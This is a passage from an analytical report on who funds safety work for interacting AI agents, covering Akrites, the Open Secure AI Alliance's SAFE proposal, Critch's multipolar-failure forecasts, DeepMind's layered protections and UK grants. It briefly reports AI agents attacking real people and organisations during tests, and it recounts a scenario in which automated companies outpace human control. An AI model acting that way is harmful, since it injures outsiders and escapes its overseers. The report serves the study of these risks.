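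In June a wider group launched Akrites, which coordinates repairs to important open-source software and takes over packages that nobody maintains (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its backers include banks and telecoms companies as well as AI developers. Ericsson and Vodafone said they would contribute money and staff. This supports the optimistic argument, because companies that depend on software are paying to repair it at the source. The launch announcement did not include a budget.

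Akrites has a lot to do, since developers have fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months, according to Varun Badhwar, who runs Endor Labs. His company sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about such flaws. Still, the figure fits the incentives, because an AI company can advertise its model by finding a flaw, while fixing the flaw is slow work that mostly helps other people.

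Both programmes mainly look for defects in individual pieces of software. They could help prevent another LiteLLM attack, but they wouldn't detect that two companies' agents give different meanings to "eligible", because neither agent has a bug to report.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and its partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists several companies from the earlier cases as partners, including Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike and Workday. The partners share tools and research for securing the whole system around a model, including its permissions, logs and connections. NVIDIA calls for shared investment in attack simulators and tests but does not say how much anyone will spend.

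Many of the contributions also promote the contributor's products. Cisco built its tool for governing agents on NVIDIA software, and Okta is preparing examples of agent identity management that use its own protocol (Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*). Others are older than the Alliance. Microsoft released its testing toolkit PyRIT in 2024, and Amazon released Cedar, a language for setting permissions, in 2023. These tools are poor evidence that the Alliance has led anyone to spend more on safety, though they may be very useful.

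NVIDIA has commercial reasons to lead this effort. It sells the chips that companies need to run open models on their own machines, and in its announcement it asks governments not to restrict such models. It can make money from a safer market without charging for the tools.

The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, SAFE would warn anyone affected, and analysts would turn repeated failures into tests and guidance for everyone. Reviews would cover the whole system, including its suppliers. SAFE could supply much of the incident data that companies have little reason to publish on their own. In September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a request for comments.

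OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing when the Alliance launched (StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*). All three work with rivals elsewhere. They support Akrites and helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024 (Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*). If they stayed out of the Alliance, SAFE would lose some of its most useful reports, since agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already attacked real targets during tests.

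### Critch's warning about many systems and many people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2020 that industry would solve some safety problems for its own reasons and neglect others. He and David Krueger had just written *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), about preventing AI disasters on the scale of human extinction. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said the most likely source of such a disaster was the external costs of competition among many AI systems and their owners.

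Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* sorts research by how many people and AI systems it involves. Companies can't sell a product that breaks whenever conditions change, so they will pay to make it robust. They also need each system to do what its user wants. Critch worried that success at this "single/single" problem, with one person and one system, would not make a society of many people and systems safe.

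The post gave each field a subjective score for how neglected it would be by 2030, with 10 the most neglected.

| Field | Score in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a user prefers | 1 | 0 |
| Training several agents to interact | 4 | 0 |
| Making AI systems and their makers accountable | 7 | 5 |

Critch predicted that companies would heavily fund research on multiple agents in order to run fleets of fast-moving machines, but would underfund the work of making those fleets accountable to everyone they affect.

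A follow-up post from 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explained why better individual systems might not be enough. In one story, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade with each other ever faster until people can no longer follow or stop them, and they use up resources that humans need to live. No single company or machine causes the disaster, and if one company slowed down, a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore wanted to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each system.

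AI systems that served their owners faithfully could still make everybody worse off, including those owners, because most of the damage each company did would fall on others. A deleted database is little evidence on the much bigger question of whether the damage could ever approach extinction.

Much of what has happened since 2020 fits the forecast. Companies have rushed to build systems of several agents, while public evidence about safety has lagged. Researchers from Cambridge and other universities examined 30 AI agents and found published, agent-specific formal safety documents for only four (Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*). A company can test an agent carefully without publishing the results, so the count measures disclosure better than effort.

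AAIF's work on tracing and the SAFE proposal are evidence against a score of 5, because both concern accountability among many companies. They are also consistent with Critch's forecast that accountability will become less neglected by 2030. If the new bodies produce standards that companies follow, the score will look too pessimistic. So far, most of what they have produced on accountability is plans.

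Critch also had a practical reason for funding shared research. Once researchers have published a way to comply with a proposed rule, a company can't as easily resist the rule by saying that nobody knows how. The EU AI Act doesn't clearly require anyone to test two companies' agents together. A cheap public test for such pairs would make it easier for lawmakers to require this testing.

### A company that did study the problem

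Large AI developers have done some work on the subject. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five researchers at Google DeepMind, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of less capable agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth coordinates the work. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

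The researchers propose four layers of protection:

- markets for agents, designed to reward safe behaviour and kept apart from the open internet and real financial systems
- safety standards for each agent
- monitoring of the whole network
- regulation

A failure that gets past one layer should meet another, provided the layers don't all fail for the same reason.

Google's research counts against the simple claim that companies only study one system serving one user. Google had reasons to pay for this work. It sells models, cloud services and tools for building agents, so it would bear more of the cost of a failure than a firm that sells only one of these. The research also gives Google influence over how others design these markets.

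But a paper costs far less than building and testing what it proposes. Tomašev and colleagues describe the scenario as relatively understudied, and say that developers build multi-agent systems mainly to improve performance and handle larger problems. Their work shows that a company will pay a few researchers to think about shared risks, but not whether Google or anyone else will pay to run the protections, particularly the ones that would slow a product down.

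### Public and charitable money

Governments and charities can pay for research that no company could profit from. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which helped inform research at one of the largest AI companies, where Tomašev and colleagues cite it on the particular dangers of multi-agent systems.

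In Britain, the government announced £8.5 million in 2024 for grants on "systemic" AI safety, which extends beyond individual models to the society around them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme aimed mainly at mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a given setting. Such guarantees might eventually help with combinations of systems, so counting either all or none of the £59 million as composition safety funding would be misleading.

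Government institutes also do some of the testing themselves. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations (Infosecurity Magazine). A company has an obvious reason to withhold such a finding, especially about its own model. Reid and colleagues don't say what their study for the Australian government cost.

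Public bodies have also joined the industry's efforts, often without paying. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Army are Associate members of AAIF. The Gates Foundation joined in October as a Gold member, a membership with a list price of $200,000.

### What the spending figures leave out

Most work on composition safety probably happens inside companies, which rarely publish their safety budgets, so total spending is probably higher than the few tens of millions of dollars one might estimate from public figures. If one large AI developer had 50 engineers testing how its agents behave with other companies' tools, at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year. That is more than either the open-source grants or the estimated AAIF dues from Gold members, and outsiders might never hear about it.

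The figures can also overstate spending, because a company may announce money it would have spent anyway or count staff who were already doing the work. Most of the $12.5 million for open-source security would have been worth spending even if AI agents did not exist. The figures also cover different periods, since AAIF collects dues every year while the Cooperative AI Foundation's $15 million was a single commitment.

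Even complete accounts would not show whether companies spend enough on safety, because that depends on how much harm another dollar of testing would prevent and who would have suffered it. A company with a large safety budget could still skip a cheap test because the losses fall on strangers, while another could spend very little because its product can't do much damage. Records of which tests companies considered and rejected, along with their estimates of the harm to people outside the company, would be more informative.
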